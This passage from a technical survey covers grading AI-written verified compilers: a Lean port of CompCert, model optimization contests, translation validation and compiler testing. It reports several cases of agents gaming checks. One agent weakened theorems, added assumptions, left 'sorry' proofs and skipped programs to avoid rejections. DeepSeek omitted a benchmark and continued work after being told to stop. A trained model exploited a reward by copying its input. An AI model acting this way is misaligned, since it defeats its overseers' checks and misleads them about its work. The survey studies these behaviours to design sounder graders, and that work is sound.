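| Automatic proofs | 22.1 | 27% |
| Guided proofs | 0.7 | 1% |
| Integration and testing | 0.4 | Less than 1% |
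| Total | 83.5 | |

The true total is higher, because about 3,000 sessions have no token counts. Most of the tokens were already processed input that the models could read from a cache, so they cost less than the total suggests. The guided sessions closed their obligations with few tokens, which suggests that the last 471 were not simply the hardest. But the two phases overlapped, and the newer model did much of the later work.

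Review took more than twice as many tokens as all the proofs together. Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped reviewing earlier, since the last problem with wide consequences came up in the third round. By contrast, Rinard says the search for proofs took up nearly all the time spent on Axon, whose agent had no original to match.

### Does the port still mean the same as CompCert?

The finished theorem relates Lean's definition of C to Lean's definition of assembly. If the agents changed the meaning of C during translation, the theorem could be true and still be the wrong one. No machine-checked proof connects the Lean definitions to the Rocq originals. The evidence consists of the reviews and of tests that compare the two compilers at three levels:

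| What the tests compared | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the compiled programs | 22,062 test cases | 37 differences, all explained |
| RTL code after each of nine stages | 18,807 programs with optimization | Identical |
| Results of individual functions in the specification | 202 functions, 37.4 million inputs | Identical |

Two of the 37 differences came from undefined behaviour. The other 35 occurred where a program passed structures to code compiled by GCC, which reads them from different places.

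Comparing RTL code gives stronger evidence than comparing outputs. If a translated optimization misses some opportunities, the compiled program is slower but still prints the right answer, so only the intermediate code reveals the mistake. To check that the test could detect such mistakes, Wang and colleagues introduced errors into seven of the stages. The comparison detected each error on at least some programs, and always at the correct stage.

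These tests run the compiler, but not the semantics of C or assembly. If the agents had left out a rule for some C operation, the theorem would prove less about the compiler, but every test would still pass. Only the reviews could catch this error, and they were incomplete. In the final round of the obligation review, 25 units lacked an accepted result, and the human waived the planned final checks after a limited repair. The port defines floating-point operations with Lean's own library, and for addition, multiplication and several others, the tests are the only evidence that they agree with CompCert's.

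Before a grader uses the Lean port as the standard for new compilers, its semantics of C and assembly need another independent reading. A grader could test the semantics directly by writing an executable version in Lean, proving that it agrees with the rules, and comparing it with CompCert's interpreter.

### The optimization campaigns

Wang and colleagues then used both versions of CompCert for what is so far the nearest thing to a graded contest. They gave three models the same task in Rocq and in Lean: to make compiled programs run faster within 24 hours of active work, while keeping the correctness theorem and a limit on compilation time. The speed tests consisted of 29 programs from CompCert's own suite and ten inputs for programs from SPEC CPU2026, a standard benchmark collection. The following table shows how much less time the compiled programs took than with the original CompCert:

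| Model | CompCert's tests, Rocq | CompCert's tests, Lean | SPEC, Rocq | SPEC, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Only GPT-6 Astra added passes with new proofs, and only in Lean. The other two models changed the rules for when existing passes apply, such as which functions to inline. Such changes often need little or no new proof, because the existing proof covers every choice.

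Two of Astra's three passes, path splitting and loop unrolling, copy code. Consider this fragment:

```
if (c) x = 1; else x = 2;
y = x * 8;
```

Path splitting copies the second line into both branches. An existing pass can then replace the multiplication with 8 in one branch and 16 in the other. Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop, so that other passes can optimize several iterations together. Astra wrote one proof for both passes. The proof shows that copying is correct whichever copy the program visits next. Astra could therefore keep adjusting the code that chooses what to copy without having to prove anything about it.

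The third pass swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other, which can reduce the number of registers a program needs at once. After the first of the two instructions, the source and compiled programs have executed different instructions, so the simulation has to track the half-finished swap. A jump from elsewhere might also go straight to the second instruction. After a simple swap, such a jump would execute one instruction too many, so the pass puts the swapped pair in a separate block and leaves the old entry point unchanged.

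Astra completed full builds of 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, using a similar number of tokens in each. This gave it more chances to find improvements in Lean, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Each model had only one run in each system, so chance may have played a part. The two versions of CompCert also differ in their libraries, file layout and build tools, as well as in the proof assistant. The Lean code came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra itself, so its style may have suited Astra.

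The starting points also differed, because the Lean team had already improved its compiler before the campaigns. Across all 39 workloads, Astra's gain over its own starting point was about 9% in Lean and 2.3% in Rocq, compared with about 3% and 1% for DeepSeek and 2.5% and 1% for Kimi. Even these numbers are rough, because the same Lean starting version was 1.8% faster, 3.2% faster and 0.4% slower than the original CompCert in the three sets of measurements. Programs also take about twice as long to compile with the Lean versions as with the original.

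A grader who runs such a contest should run each model several times and hide the programs that decide the result, because Astra and DeepSeek could tune their changes to the programs they were measured on. Wang and colleagues found no code that recognized particular benchmarks, but some rules were very narrow, such as an extra round of unrolling for certain loops that contain a division. The grader should also do the measuring. DeepSeek left one of the 29 programs out of its Lean results and used different SPEC settings, so the team had to measure its versions again. In both runs, DeepSeek also came across records of earlier optimization work and carried on, although it had been told to stop and ask for a review.

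### Templates, guidance and cost

In both projects the agents started from a finished human proof, so the results don't show that agents can prove an arbitrary compiler correct. Paraskevopoulou's agent adapted the proof of a related pass, and Wang's agents had a proof of the same theorem in another proof assistant. Paraskevopoulou lists a closely related proof, an expert to give guidance and a capable model as preconditions for the result, and leaves open what happens when one of them is missing.

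There is some evidence that agents can write proofs with less help from existing ones. CompCert had no proofs of path splitting, loop unrolling or instruction scheduling for Astra to copy, although the proofs of its other RTL passes showed the general approach. Zhou and colleagues also tested RAIN on a Rocq project that appeared only after the release of the model it used. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts, so its results don't depend on the model having seen the proofs in training. But each task removed the proof of only one theorem and left the surrounding definitions and lemmas in place, and choosing good definitions and lemmas is much of the work in a new compiler proof.

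The guidance differed in kind as well as amount:

| | CertiRocq pass | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages | 114 | 1,071 |
| Lines of Rocq or Lean per message | 68 | 366 |
| Help with the mathematics | Several proof ideas | Three technical suggestions, mainly about register allocation |
| Cost | Within the limits of one Claude subscription | At least 83.5 billion tokens |

Most messages in the CompCert project assigned work, scheduled reviews or asked about progress, and 117 reviewed or discussed technical questions. The lower need for mathematical help may be due to the closer template, the newer models or both. Message counts are also a poor measure of the expertise required. A grader who compares agents should therefore decide in advance what guidance to allow, such as only a standard message telling the agent to continue, and should publish any mathematical hint with the result.

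A graded task should take far fewer tokens than the port did. Astra's campaigns used about 450 million tokens in Lean and 500 million in Rocq, which is roughly half a percent of what the port needed. Most of the port's tokens went to translating definitions and checking that they still meant the same thing. A grader who sets the task in the proof assistant where the semantics already exists avoids that work.

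## Grading each compilation separately

Translation validation avoids the proof repairs that follow changes to a verified compiler, because it judges only the output of each run:

1. The compiler translates a program `p` into a program `c`. It may also produce a certificate `w`, which explains why `c` behaves like `p`.
2. A checker compares `p` with `c`, using `w` as a guide, and accepts or rejects the pair.
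3. If the checker accepts, the user receives `c`. If it rejects, the user receives an error message, or less optimized code that already has a proof behind it.

The grader can then fix a target theorem for the checker:

```
For all programs p and c, and every certificate w,
  if check(p, c, w) accepts,
  then the behaviours of c refine those of p.
```

The theorem holds for every certificate, so even a deliberately misleading one can't get a wrong program accepted. A compiler that releases only accepted output therefore satisfies the refinement theorem for all programs, although nobody has proved anything about how the compiler works. The checker has to receive the real source program, since a certificate could otherwise prove something about a different program. A checker that rejects everything also satisfies the theorem, just like a compiler that reports an error for every program, so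 the grader has to measure separately how often the checker accepts.

### CompCert's register allocator

A function may use hundreds of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. A register allocator decides which variables share a register and which go on the stack. A good assignment takes a complicated algorithm to find but is fairly simple to check, so Rideau and Leroy (*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, 2010) wrote a validator for this pass of CompCert and proved it correct in Rocq.

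Take a function that receives `x` in register `r1` and `y` in `r2`, and returns its result in `r1`:

| Before allocation | Correct allocation | Faulty allocation |
|---|---|---|
| `z = x + y` | `r2 = r1 + r2` | `r1 = r1 + r2` |
| `w = z * x` | `r1 = r2 * r1` | `r1 = r1 * r1` |
| `return w` | `return` | `return` |

For `x = 2` and `y = 3`, the correct version returns 10, but the faulty one returns 25 because it overwrites `x` before the program has finished using it.

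The validator works backwards and collects the equations that must hold at each point. In the correct version, `w = r1` must hold at the return, so `z = r2` and `x = r1` must hold before the multiplication. Before the addition, `x = r1` and `y = r2` must hold. The function receives its arguments in those registers, so the validator accepts. In the faulty version, `z = r1` and `x = r1` must both hold before the multiplication. The addition puts a new value into `r1` but leaves `x` unchanged, so `x = r1` is not guaranteed and the validator rejects.

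The allocator gives the validator only one hint, a map from the new instructions to the old ones. Any instruction outside the map must be a plain copy, for example from a register to the stack.

The validator also relies on the semantics' treatment of undefined behaviour. Consider this C function body, where `d` is a parameter:

```
int q;
if (d > 0) q = 60 / d;
if (d > 0) return q;
return 0;
```

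The validator works backwards without using the fact that the two conditions agree, so it derives an equation that requires `q` to match some register at the start, when `q` has no value yet. A naive check would reject this valid program. Rideau and Leroy's validator ignores the equation, because a program that reads an uninitialized variable has undefined behaviour.

The validator has 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof, whereas CompCert's earlier allocator needed 4,300 lines of proof. On CompCert's test suite, the validator raised no false alarms and found several mistakes in a new method of moving values between registers and the stack. The validator added 6% to compilation time. If it rejects a compilation, the compiler stops, and the theorem doesn't rule this out for valid programs.

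### Moving an assignment out of a loop

Other optimizations depend on facts that a checker would struggle to find by itself. The optimizer has already worked them out, so it can write them into the certificate. Here an optimizer moves a constant assignment in front of a loop:

```
Original:                     Optimized:

while (i < n) {               k = 8;
  k = 8;                      while (i < n) {
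  s = s + k;                    s = s + k;
  i = i + 1;                    i = i + 1;
}                             }
```

The compiler introduced `k` itself, so the value of `k` after the loop doesn't matter. A certificate for this change could contain:

```
Invariant:  k = 8 everywhere in the optimized loop.
Relation:   s, i and n have the same values in both programs.
            Just before s = s + k, so does k.
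Matching:   when the optimized program enters the loop body,
            the original enters it and executes k = 8.
```

The checker verifies these claims one instruction at a time. The assignment before the loop makes the invariant true when the loop is first reached. The two instructions in the loop don't change `k`, so the invariant still holds when the next iteration begins. Both programs therefore add 8 to `s` in every iteration and leave the loop in the same iteration, so the checker accepts the compilation.

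Now suppose the loop gives `k` two values:

```
Original:                     Optimized:

while (i < n) {               k = 8;
  k = 8;                      while (i < n) {
  s = s + k;                    s = s + k;
  k = 3;                        k = 3;
  s = s + k;                    s = s + k;
  i = i + 1;                    i = i + 1;
}                             }
```

The optimizer outputs the same claim, that `k = 8` everywhere in the loop. After the assignment `k = 3`, the claim becomes `3 = 8`, so the checker rejects it. If `s` starts at 0 and the loop runs twice, the original program computes 22 and the optimized program computes 17.

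This is the false assumption, mentioned in the first section, that an early version of Axon's loop optimization made.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes the 31 conditions that Axon's checker tests. One requires every division in the optimized program to correspond to a division in the original with the same divisor, or with a divisor that can't be zero. This condition would stop an optimizer from moving `k / d` in front of a loop that might never run, the mistake described in the section on C.

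### How Axon combines proofs and certificates

Claude Code wrote all of Axon, a compiler from a small Fortran-inspired language to ARM assembly. A proof covers the translation without optimizations, and nine optimization passes rely on certificates. If the checker rejects a pass's result, the compiler keeps the code it had before that pass.

This design makes it possible to prove a totality theorem, which states that the compiler produces code for every well-formed program. A program is well formed if it passes the type checker, declares no variable twice, avoids reserved names and contains no `goto`. Rinard points out that if the basic translation had also used certificates, a meaningful totality theorem would have been practically unprovable, because the checker could have rejected a step that has no fallback.

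| Part of Axon | Lines of Lean | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Source semantics | 200 | Rinard's quick reading |
| Assembly semantics | 500 | Rinard's quick reading |
| Parser and assembly printer | 1,230 | Rinard's quick reading |
| Optimizations, including certificate generation | 1,350 | The checker, on every run |
| Certificate checker | 1,000 | A proof of over 4,500 lines |

Besides the bugs mentioned in the first section, each technique caught others:

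| Technique | Bug |
|---|---|
| Tests | The code for remainders overwrote a register that it still needed. |
| Tests | The code for array bounds branched on a register that didn't hold the result of the check. |
| Proof | Variables that appeared only in boolean expressions could end up without a register or stack slot. |
| Proof | Two register names could refer to the same machine register, so a write to one changed the other. |
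| Certificates | After removing an unused assignment, the optimizer claimed that the variable still had the assigned value. |

When a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left a `sorry` in the proof and explained why that was acceptable. Rinard had to redirect it to the original goal. A target theorem fixed by the grader would prevent all three at the top level.

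### What a ready-made semantics would have changed

Rinard later tested the processor model that the agent had written. A script generated random instruction sequences, ran each one in the model and on a real Mac, and compared the results. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. There were five underlying defects: three in the program that prints the assembly code, one in the model, and one in both.

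The defect that both shared affected comparisons of floating-point numbers. The model compared the numbers' bit patterns as if they were integers, which reverses the order of negative numbers. Axon's correctness theorem was therefore about a machine on which −1.0 is less than −2.0. The defect in the model alone affected shifts by more than 63 places.

An established processor model would probably have had neither error. It would also have exposed a problem with an optimization that replaces a multiplication and an addition with a single instruction. ARM processors round the result of this instruction once, but both of Axon's semantics define it as two operations, each rounded. Under an accurate model, the optimization could change a program's result, so the agent would have had to drop it or change the source semantics to allow it.

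The three printing errors would have remained, because they occur after the last step the theorem covers. Using an existing source language would also have made the task much harder. Axon's language has no functions and only one-dimensional arrays, so the 34 days are weak evidence of how long an agent would need for C or ML.

### The price of a full proof

In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard had Claude Code build the same optimizations twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof:

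| Optimization | Agent's time with certificates | Agent's time with a full proof | Lines of proof added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| Removing unreachable code and unused assignments | 1 h 05 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

The certificate versions needed no proofs of their own, but the agent spent almost four more hours extending the checker and its proof. If we count that work, the full proofs took roughly four times the effort of the certificate versions, rather than about ten times. A compiler with many optimizations can spread the work on the checker over all of them.

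The agent repeatedly weakened the fully proved optimizations to make them easier to prove. At first, it removed unused assignments of only three of the nine kinds, and only if nothing anywhere in the program read the variable. A correctness theorem alone would have allowed all of these restrictions, and Rinard had to ask for each one to be removed.

Certificates add time to every compilation. For these optimizations, checking a certificate took much longer than optimizing the program and writing the certificate. On one small benchmark, the certificate version of constant propagation took almost three times as long as the proved version. But on the largest benchmark, the proved version took almost ten times as long as the certificate version, because the agent had chosen slower algorithms that were easier to reason about. Graders who limit compilation time should count the checker's running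 time toward the limit.

### A checker for any two languages

CompCert's validator and Axon's checker each work for particular languages. KEQ, a tool built on the K framework, takes the semantics of the source and target languages as input. *Language-parametric compiler validation with application to LLVM* (Kasampalis, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents it as the first equivalence checker of this kind.

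Besides the two programs and the two semantics, KEQ needs a list of synchronization points. Each point pairs a place in one program with a place in the other and specifies which values must agree there. In the loop example, one point could pair the two loop tests and require equal values of `s`, `i` and `n`. KEQ runs both programs from one point to the next, using symbols for the unknown values. If the required values always agree at the next point, the programs are equivalent.

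The points serve as a certificate, and a separate program has to generate them for each kind of transformation. Only the points at the start and end have to come from a trusted source. If the final point didn't require equal results, KEQ could accept two programs that return different numbers.

The main tests used LLVM. Kasampalis (2021), in *Translation Validation for Compilation Verification*, applied KEQ to 4,732 functions from GCC's source code that used only supported features:

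| LLVM phase | Functions validated |
|---|---|
| Choosing processor instructions | 4,331 (91.5%) |
| Register allocation | 4,574 (96.7%) |

The first phase translates between two different languages, and LLVM had to provide a few hints about the translation. For register allocation, the generator computed the points without help from the compiler. LLVM is mature, so most of the remaining functions probably reflect limits of the validator rather than bugs in LLVM.

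A grader whose language is defined in K can use KEQ instead of writing a checker from scratch. *P4K* (2018), which defines the network language P4 in K, used an early version of KEQ to compare a small P4 program with its translation into a simple C-like language. KEVM could provide the target semantics for an Ethereum compiler, but the grader would still need a K definition of the source language and a generator for the points. KEQ's algorithm has been proved correct, but the tool itself, like K's prover, has to be trusted.

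### A validator as a training reward

A checker's verdict can also train the model that writes the code. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters to optimize functions in LLVM's intermediate representation. Alive2, an automatic validator for that language, judged each attempt. In the basic version, the reward was:

```
reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b
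```

Here `t` is 1 if the answer has the required format, `a` is 1 if Alive2 accepts it, and `m` is 1 if it is correct and identical to the output of LLVM's optimizer. `b` measures how similar the answer's text is to LLVM's output, from 0 to 1. An exact match scores 4, and a wrong answer can't score more than 2.

A correct copy of the input scores at least 2, which makes copying attractive to a model that often gets things wrong. The untrained model already did this most of the time:

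| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with changes | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Accepted, but a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Behaviour differs | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Alive2 could not decide | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The untrained model would have scored 73% on acceptance alone. In the last stage of training, Fang and colleagues switched to a reward that was zero unless Alive2 accepted the code and the code's estimated running time was lower than before. By that estimate, the trained model's code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for code from LLVM's handwritten optimizer.

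The high acceptance rate depends partly on the choice of functions. Fang and colleagues kept only those for which Alive2 could already prove LLVM's own optimization correct, which excluded many functions that are hard to validate. Alive2 was also wrong about a couple of test cases, probably because it checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop. A model in training could learn to exploit such errors, so a checker proved correct would make a safer reward.

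### Turning acceptances and rejections into a grade

A rejection can mean that the output is wrong, that the certificate is wrong although the output is right, or that the checker is too weak to recognize a valid certificate. Rinard's tests of Axon give an idea of how often each happens. He ran the compiler on thousands of random programs, and an agent traced the rejections to 14 causes. Going by Rinard's descriptions, they divide as follows:

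| Cause of rejection | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 1 | The register allocator overwrote a value that the program still needed. |
| Wrong certificate | 5 | A certificate matched a jump with one instruction too many. |
| Weak checker | 8 | The checker demanded evidence for a branch that the program never takes. |

A grader who counted every rejection as a compiler bug would have been wrong about 13 of the 14 causes. After a rejection, the grader should therefore first run the source and compiled programs on the same inputs. If the source program has no undefined behaviour and the compiled program does something the source doesn't allow, the compiler's output is wrong. If the runs agree, it is still unknown whether the output is correct.

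The submitter can then try again with a new certificate for the same output. This is safe because the checker's theorem covers every certificate. A submitter who thinks the checker is at fault can extend it, as long as they prove the same theorem for the extended version. The agent did this for all eight weaknesses in Axon's checker. The grader should not allow such changes to an unproved checker, because the easiest way to avoid rejections is to remove a condition from the checker.

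The number of rejections is also a poor score, because an optimizer that never changes anything would have none. In one case, the agent removed a rejection from the count by making the loop optimization skip the affected programs, which left the compiled code no faster than before. The optimization had been correct, but the agent judged that a better certificate wasn't worth the effort. It is better to count the programs for which the checker accepts a real improvement, and to list wrong outputs and open cases separately.

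Whether a grade applies to untested programs depends on where the checker runs. If the checker is part of the submitted compiler, as in Axon, an optimizer that handles only some loops correctly is harmless, because the checker will also catch its mistakes on programs the grader never tried. If the checker runs only during grading, its results apply only to the graded programs, just as each EquiVM proof applies only to a single contract. The same optimizer could then pass a test set in which no loop assigns two constants to one variable, but miscompile a user's program that contains such a loop.

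## Grading by running programs against an executable semantics

Some submissions come with no proof or certificates. If the language has an executable semantics, the grader can still run test programs under the semantics and through the submitted tool, then compare the results.

### From a random program to a verdict

The grader repeats these steps, usually many thousands of times:

1. Generate a program.
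2. Run it under the executable semantics, with a limit on the number of steps.
3. Discard it if it has undefined behaviour.
4. Run it through the submitted tool. For a compiler, this means compiling the program and running the result.
5. Compare the observable behaviours.
6. If they differ, shrink the program to a few lines that still show the difference.

For a deterministic language, the possible verdicts are:

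| Run under the semantics | Run through the tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ends normally | Same output and exit code | Pass |
| Ends normally | Anything else, including a refusal to compile | Fail |
| Goes wrong | Anything | Discard |
| Reaches the step limit | Output contradicts the output so far | Fail |
| Reaches the step limit | Output agrees so far | Undecided |
| Needs an unsupported feature | Anything | Discard |

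If the tool finishes a program that reached the step limit in the semantics, the grader can run the semantics again with a higher limit. Programs that reach the limit are worth keeping, because a compiler can wrongly end a program that should run forever.

The grader should also examine the discarded test programs, because a missing rule in the semantics can make both tests and proofs miss compiler bugs. Campbell (2012) looked for such omissions in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, after tests of a Clight semantics revealed one involving function pointers. Campbell wrote an interpreter for CompCert C and proved that its steps agree with the original rules, except for calls to some external functions. Running test programs on the interpreter exposed bugs in both the semantics and the compiler.

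### Comparing compilers with each other

Without an executable semantics, a tester can use differential testing, which means compiling the same program with several compilers and comparing the results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) did this with Csmith, their generator of random C programs, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables, and if the checksums differ between compilers, they presume the majority result is right.

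In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CompCert compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to code that returned 0, although the right side can only be 0 or 1. This bug and five similar ones were in a part of the front end that had no proof at the time. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover such conversions. About six years of processor time turned up no wrong code from CompCert's stages between the front end and assembly code, where every other compiler had bugs.

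An executable semantics gives the tester an answer that doesn't depend on any compiler. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```
int foo(void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the function must return 0. When compiled with the GCC version in one release of Ubuntu Linux, it returned 1 at every optimization level, so comparing GCC's optimized code with its unoptimized code would not have revealed the bug. A second compiler would have revealed a disagreement, but testers would have needed a third to suggest which was wrong.

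Voting among C compilers works well in practice. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. The semantics matters more when a new language has only one compiler, or when the submission's developers modeled it on the reference compiler and may have copied its mistakes.

### Keeping test programs valid

Even for C, comparing compilers can't establish that a test program has a defined meaning. Generating programs without trying to avoid undefined behaviour, then discarding the invalid ones, works only for small programs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr explain in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020) that large programs generated this way would almost always have undefined behaviour. But large programs are useful for finding bugs. Csmith found the most compiler crashes with programs of about 81 kilobytes.

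Good generators therefore produce programs that avoid undefined behaviour. Csmith puts checks around arithmetic that might overflow. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable and changes any operation that would be undefined. For example, if `a` is 2147483647 and `b` is 1, it replaces `a + b` with `a - b`. The program then needs no checks, so the compiler has more ordinary arithmetic to optimize. With such a generator, the discard step is mainly a safeguard, but it becomes essential if the test programs come from a source without this guarantee, such as an AI agent.

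Shrinking can also make a valid program invalid. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, show how with this program:

```
int main(void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose a faulty compiler produces a program that returns something other than 3. A shrinking tool deletes parts of the source program and keeps any smaller version for which the faulty compiler and a correct one still give different results. If it deletes `x = 2;`, the program reads an uninitialized variable, and even GCC and Clang give different results for it. The tool keeps this version because the results differ, although it no longer demonstrates a bug. The tool then continues shrinking from there and will probably never return to the original problem.

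According to *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, this is "roughly 100% likely" if nobody checks for undefined behaviour. *An Executable Semantics For C Is Useful* recommends running suspicious programs under a semantics before reporting a bug. It cites the compiler vendor Keil, which found that fewer than 1% of the reports it received described real bugs.

The semantics also provides the new correct answer each time part of a test program is deleted. YARPGen could write the expected answer into each test program, but shrinking the program would often change that answer, so Livinskii and colleagues chose to compare the outputs of different compilers instead.

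### Claude's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a C compiler that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in two weeks. The compiler cost just under $20,000, has 100,000 lines of Rust and can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests. On x86 it needs GCC for the 16-bit code that starts the kernel, and even with optimizations on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with them off.

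The agents used GCC as a reference. When the kernel didn't work, a script compiled a random selection of its files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If this mixed kernel worked, the faulty file was among those GCC had compiled. An executable semantics of C could not have replaced GCC here, because it would have had to run an entire kernel, including its assembly code.

The compiler did worse on random programs than on the test suites. In early results posted on GitHub, it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, then tested it further with YARPGen, shrinking each failing program and asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, he found no more miscompilations in about 200,000 new YARPGen programs or about 200,000 Csmith programs.

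Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs concerned the width or sign of integers. One of the shrunken programs comes down to this calculation:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

A 32-bit `unsigned` variable can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295, so `a` is in range. On the 64-bit x86 processor, `long` has 64 bits and can represent every 32-bit `unsigned` value, so C converts `a` to `long` without changing its value. Since 3 × 1,119,164,001 = 3,357,492,003, the division gives 1,119,164,001 with a remainder of 2. The quotient fits in an `int`, so the program must print 1119164001.

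If a compiler treats the same 32 bits as a signed number, the dividend becomes 3,357,492,005 − 4,294,967,296 = −937,475,291, and the division gives −312,491,763. In one of the 11 bugs, the compiler similarly treated many unsigned 32-bit values as if they would fit into a signed 32-bit integer, and so used an invalid shortcut for division.

None of these tests used a formal semantics. YARPGen has, in effect, a built-in interpreter that predicts the right answer for its own programs, while the Csmith tests compared compilers. A semantics would have helped with one badly shrunken program that contained undefined behaviour. Codex went far astray trying to fix the supposed bug, and Regehr noticed and threw the work away, but in an automated process the mistake might have gone unnoticed. If the shrinking tool had run every smaller version under a semantics that detects undefined behaviour, Codex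 would never have received the program.

Both generators produce only valid programs, so they don't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Jones found in *An LLM generated C compiler* that Claude's compiler handles correct C well but is very poor at detecting errors. If the semantics includes typing rules, as those of CakeML and WebAssembly do, a grader can introduce errors into valid programs and check that the tool rejects them. Jones also found that at least one of the compiler's optimizations appears to do nothing. Comparing the outputs of compiled programs can't reveal this, but the stage-by-stage comparison used in the Lean port of CompCert can.

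### What 200,000 passing tests establish

Suppose a compiler miscompiles a proportion `p` of the programs that a generator produces. If the tests are independent, the probability that `n` of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. For 200,000 tests, this probability is 5% when

```
(1 − p)^200000 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / 200000 = 0.000015
```

A clean run would be even less likely at a higher failure rate, so a grader can conclude with 95% confidence that the compiler miscompiles fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 such programs. For any large number n of tests without a failure, the 95% limit is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million tests.

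For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. The failure rates were:

| Compiler | Lowest rate per 100,000 programs | Highest rate per 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.0 to 4.5 | 5.4 | 42.6 |
| LLVM 1.9 to 2.8 | 0.2 | 7,542 |

The repaired version of Claude's compiler appears to do better than any of these GCC versions. But Yang and colleagues tested five optimization levels, and Regehr points out that most bugs in mature compilers are in their optimizers, whereas Claude's compiler hardly optimizes. A compiler with the lowest LLVM rate would have about a two-in-three chance of passing 200,000 tests in a row, so a clean run is weak evidence that no bugs remain.

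The early tests of Claude's compiler were much too small for such comparisons. The compiler failed 14 of 101 tests with Csmith's programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22% for the failure rate. It had 5 failures with YARPGen's programs, which gives an interval of about 2% to 11%. The intervals overlap, so these results are weak evidence that Csmith's programs were harder for the compiler than YARPGen's.

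Passing is also weaker evidence of correctness when a developer can make repeated attempts. A compiler that miscompiles 1.5 in 100,000 programs has a 5% chance of passing 200,000 tests. If its developer can submit it unchanged 20 times, with new test programs each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The grader should limit the number of attempts or increase the number of tests.

More importantly, the limit applies only to programs like those generated. In 2011, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. A compiler could have got all floating-point arithmetic wrong and still passed every test. Even within the features it covers, a generator favours certain patterns and eventually stops finding bugs. After Csmith stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many, and YARPGen later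 found more than 220 in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. Once a generator stops finding bugs, the grader will probably learn more from a different generator than from another million programs from the same one.

AI agents make it easier to write another generator. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes one that a programmer wrote with Codex in early 2026. Within a few weeks it had found five bugs in one of LLVM's optimization passes, and new bugs then took longer to find.

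### Slow interpreters and missing features

Researchers usually put ease of proof ahead of speed when they write a semantics, though WasmRef-Isabelle, the interpreter that Wasmtime's developers use, is an exception. Campbell notes that CompCert's memory model records changes to memory as long chains of functions, which was inefficient but fast enough for Campbell's tests. In a 2013 email, John Regehr recommended the C analysis tool Frama-C for detecting undefined behaviour because it was much faster than the checker based on the K semantics.

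If the semantics is slow, the grader can first compare the submitted tool with an ordinary compiler, then use the semantics to run only the programs on which the two disagree. This saves a lot of time but misses any bug the two share.

Another method is to use one slow run for several tests. As *Soliduzz* (2026), which presents a tool for testing smart-contract compilers, explains, changing statements that a program doesn't execute on a given input leaves its behaviour on that input unchanged. Take this line:

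```
if (n > 10) s = s * 2;
```

If `n` is 3, the assignment never runs. The grader can replace it with any other valid code, and the program must still give the answer that the semantics gave for the original. The compiler doesn't have the value of `n`, so it has to translate the new code and may make a mistake. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that the argument for such a change amounts to a small theorem about the language. With a mechanized semantics, a grader could prove it. Variants of the same program are not independent, though, so the grader shouldn't count them as separate tests when calculating the failure rate.

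This method can only grade the features that the executable semantics supports, and CompCert's interpreter, for example, lacks most C library functions. It is best to leave unsupported features out of the generated programs, list them with the result, and test them separately. The separate tests can compare the tool's output with that of other compilers.

### Programs with several correct results

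CompCert's interpreter can list every allowed result, but this is practical only for short programs. Csmith avoids the problem by generating programs whose output doesn't depend on the order of evaluation.

A looser comparison is faster but can accept wrong behaviour. *Reasoning from Traces* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) compares runs of the same C program compiled for an ordinary processor and for WebAssembly. C allows some function calls to happen in different orders, so the method matches calls by function and recorded values, regardless of order. It also adjusts values such as memory addresses, which naturally differ between the two versions. This suits its purpose of locating the cause of a known difference, but it would be too lenient for grading because it could accept a compiler that swapped the calls in `f(); g();`, whose order C fixes.

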